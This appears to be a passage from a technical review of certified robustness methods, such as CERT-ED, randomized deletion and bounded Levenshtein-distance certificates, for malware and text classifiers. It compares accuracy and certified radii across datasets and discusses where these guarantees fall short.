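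Outside the certified radius, smoothing can make a model easier to fool. On one set of programs, the Slack attack succeeded more often against the smoothed detector than the undefended one. On a second set, smoothing reduced Slack's success rate from 96.0% to 43.9% but raised the GAMMA attack's from 76.2% to 100%.

### Text, counted in words

CERT-ED applies the same deletions to words, with RoBERTa as the classifier. Each cell shows clean accuracy, followed by the median certified radius in words:

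| Words deleted | News topics | Film reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.8% / 0 | 94.3% / 0 | 98.2% / 0 |
| 80% | 93.3% / 2 | 89.6% / 1 | 97.8% / 3 |
| 90% | 91.7% / 3 | 88.3% / 2 | 97.8% / 6 |
| 95% | 87.8% / 3 | 85.6% / 3 | 97.8% / 10 |
| 99% | 25.1% / 0 | 68.0% / 6 | 84.2% / 25 |

At 90% deletion, the radius for spam reaches six, the largest possible, but the radius for film reviews reaches only two. A radius of two corresponds to a vote share between 69% and 77%, so about a quarter of the shortened copies of a typical review get the other label. This is plausible for a task where a single "not" can matter. The news texts average 38 words, so deleting 99% leaves less than half a word on average, and accuracy falls to that of guessing among four topics.

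Huang and colleagues show certified accuracy only in plots, but the median certified radii imply a minimum. At least half of the texts have a radius at or above the median, so certified accuracy at that radius is at least clean accuracy minus 50 percentage points. For the model with 90% deletion, the next table compares this minimum with accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Dataset | Median radius | Certified accuracy at that radius, at least | Accuracy after strongest attack | Same for undefended model |
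|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 3 | 41.7% | 54.4% | 22.1% |
| Film reviews | 2 | 38.3% | 49.9% | 8.0% |
| Spam | 6 | 47.8% | 94.3% | 36.2% |
| Satirical news | 5 | 43.2% | 81.8% | 50.7% |

In the film-review row, the true accuracy under two edits may be higher than 49.9%, because the attacks could make more than two edits. The row therefore doesn't prove that this accuracy lies between 38.3% and 49.9%. To establish an upper bound, the researchers would have had to limit the attacks to two words as well.

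They also counted any attack that took longer than ten minutes as a failure. Every run of CLARE on the satirical news timed out, so accuracy stayed at its original 93.2%, which gives no information about the model's robustness. The time limit also affects comparisons between defences. On news topics, CLARE averaged 8,891 queries to CERT-ED but only 4,253 to RanMASK, a slower defence that masks words instead of deleting them. RanMASK's accuracy after the attack was higher, at 77.3% compared with 67.9%, but this may be partly because its slowness left CLARE time for fewer queries.

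### Bounding how fast the output can change

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid sampling altogether. They bound how far one edit can move a convolutional network's scores. If the correct label leads another by a margin g, and one edit can change that margin by at most G, the radius is

certified radius = ⌊g / G⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With several competing labels, the smallest of these radii counts.

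To find G, they follow an edit through the network. Inserting or deleting a character changes the input by at most the length of that character's embedding, and replacing one changes it by at most the distance between two embeddings. The larger of these limits is M(E). Each convolutional layer can then enlarge the change by at most a factor M(K), which comes from the sizes of its weights, and the final layer by at most the size of the difference between the two labels' weights:

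G = (weight difference) · M(K₁) · M(K₂) · … · M(E)

Suppose M(E) is 0.5, two layers have factors of 1.5 and 1.2, and the weight difference is 1. Then G is 0.9, and a margin of 2.0 gives a radius of two edits. The product usually overestimates the effect of an edit, because the layers rarely all enlarge the change as much as they can. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore train their networks to keep G at no more than 1.

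The certificate holds with certainty rather than with 95% probability, and computing it takes a single run of the network. The reported speedup over existing approaches is at least 10,000-fold. But certified accuracy on news topic classification was only 38.80% against one character edit and 13.93% against two.

CERT-ED with 80% deletion has a median radius of two words on the same dataset, so its certified accuracy at two words is at least 43.3%. Any two character edits that don't change the spaces affect at most two words, so CERT-ED covers them as well. It uses a much larger model and 5,000 shortened copies of each text. With 90% deletion, each news text took 2.4 seconds.

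### Certificates for replacements only

Many certificates for text cover only replacements. One older method computes a range for every coordinate of the input and passes the ranges through the network. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that this requires a fixed-length input, which rules out insertions and deletions. The ranges also become useless if any word may replace any other, because they then include every sentence of that length. Researchers therefore limited each word's replacements to a short list of synonyms.

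RanMASK allows any replacement but still compares texts position by position, as does *CluCERT* (2025), a method for language models. None of these guarantees covers an attack that inserts even one word, and BAE and CLARE both have versions that insert words.

Text-CRS claims to certify insertions and deletions too, by limiting how far the words move in total. Huang and colleagues show that it can't guarantee robustness to even one arbitrary deletion in a text of more than two words. For example, deleting the first of ten words moves each of the other nine forward one place and moves the gap back nine places, for a total of 18, but the largest total Text-CRS can certify for ten words is ten.

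Certificates with equal radii can therefore give different amounts of protection. To compare CERT-ED with RanMASK, Huang and colleagues count the texts that each certificate covers. On film reviews, both have a median radius of two at a rate of 90%, but CERT-ED covers about three times as many texts, at least 10^14.5 compared with 10^14.0. Nearly all of these texts are reviews containing random words, which no attacker would send, so the ratio is a poor measure of protection from plausible attacks.

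### When the label should change

A certificate covers every edit within its radius, including edits that change the meaning. In the RS-Del paper, Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A classifier with a certified radius of one must give all three the same label, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. A larger radius is a defect when edits within it change the correct label.

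Edits that invalidate the original label matter less for malware than for text. Many of the files within 22 byte edits of a malicious file no longer run, and Huang and colleagues accept this because guarding against useless files only makes the guarantee stronger than necessary. In text, such an edit usually produces another readable text with a different correct label. The CERT-ED paper acknowledges that a few edits can change the meaning, especially in sentiment analysis, where one adjective may decide the label. Fake-news detection usually depends on more of the text.

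Synonym certificates avoid the problem only if their lists are good, and the lists used by attacks often aren't. In fact checking, even a short list can allow a substitution that makes a true claim false. If a classifier correctly labels BODEGA's true claim about a "1986 film" as credible and has a certified radius of one word, it is guaranteed to label the false "1987" version as credible too.
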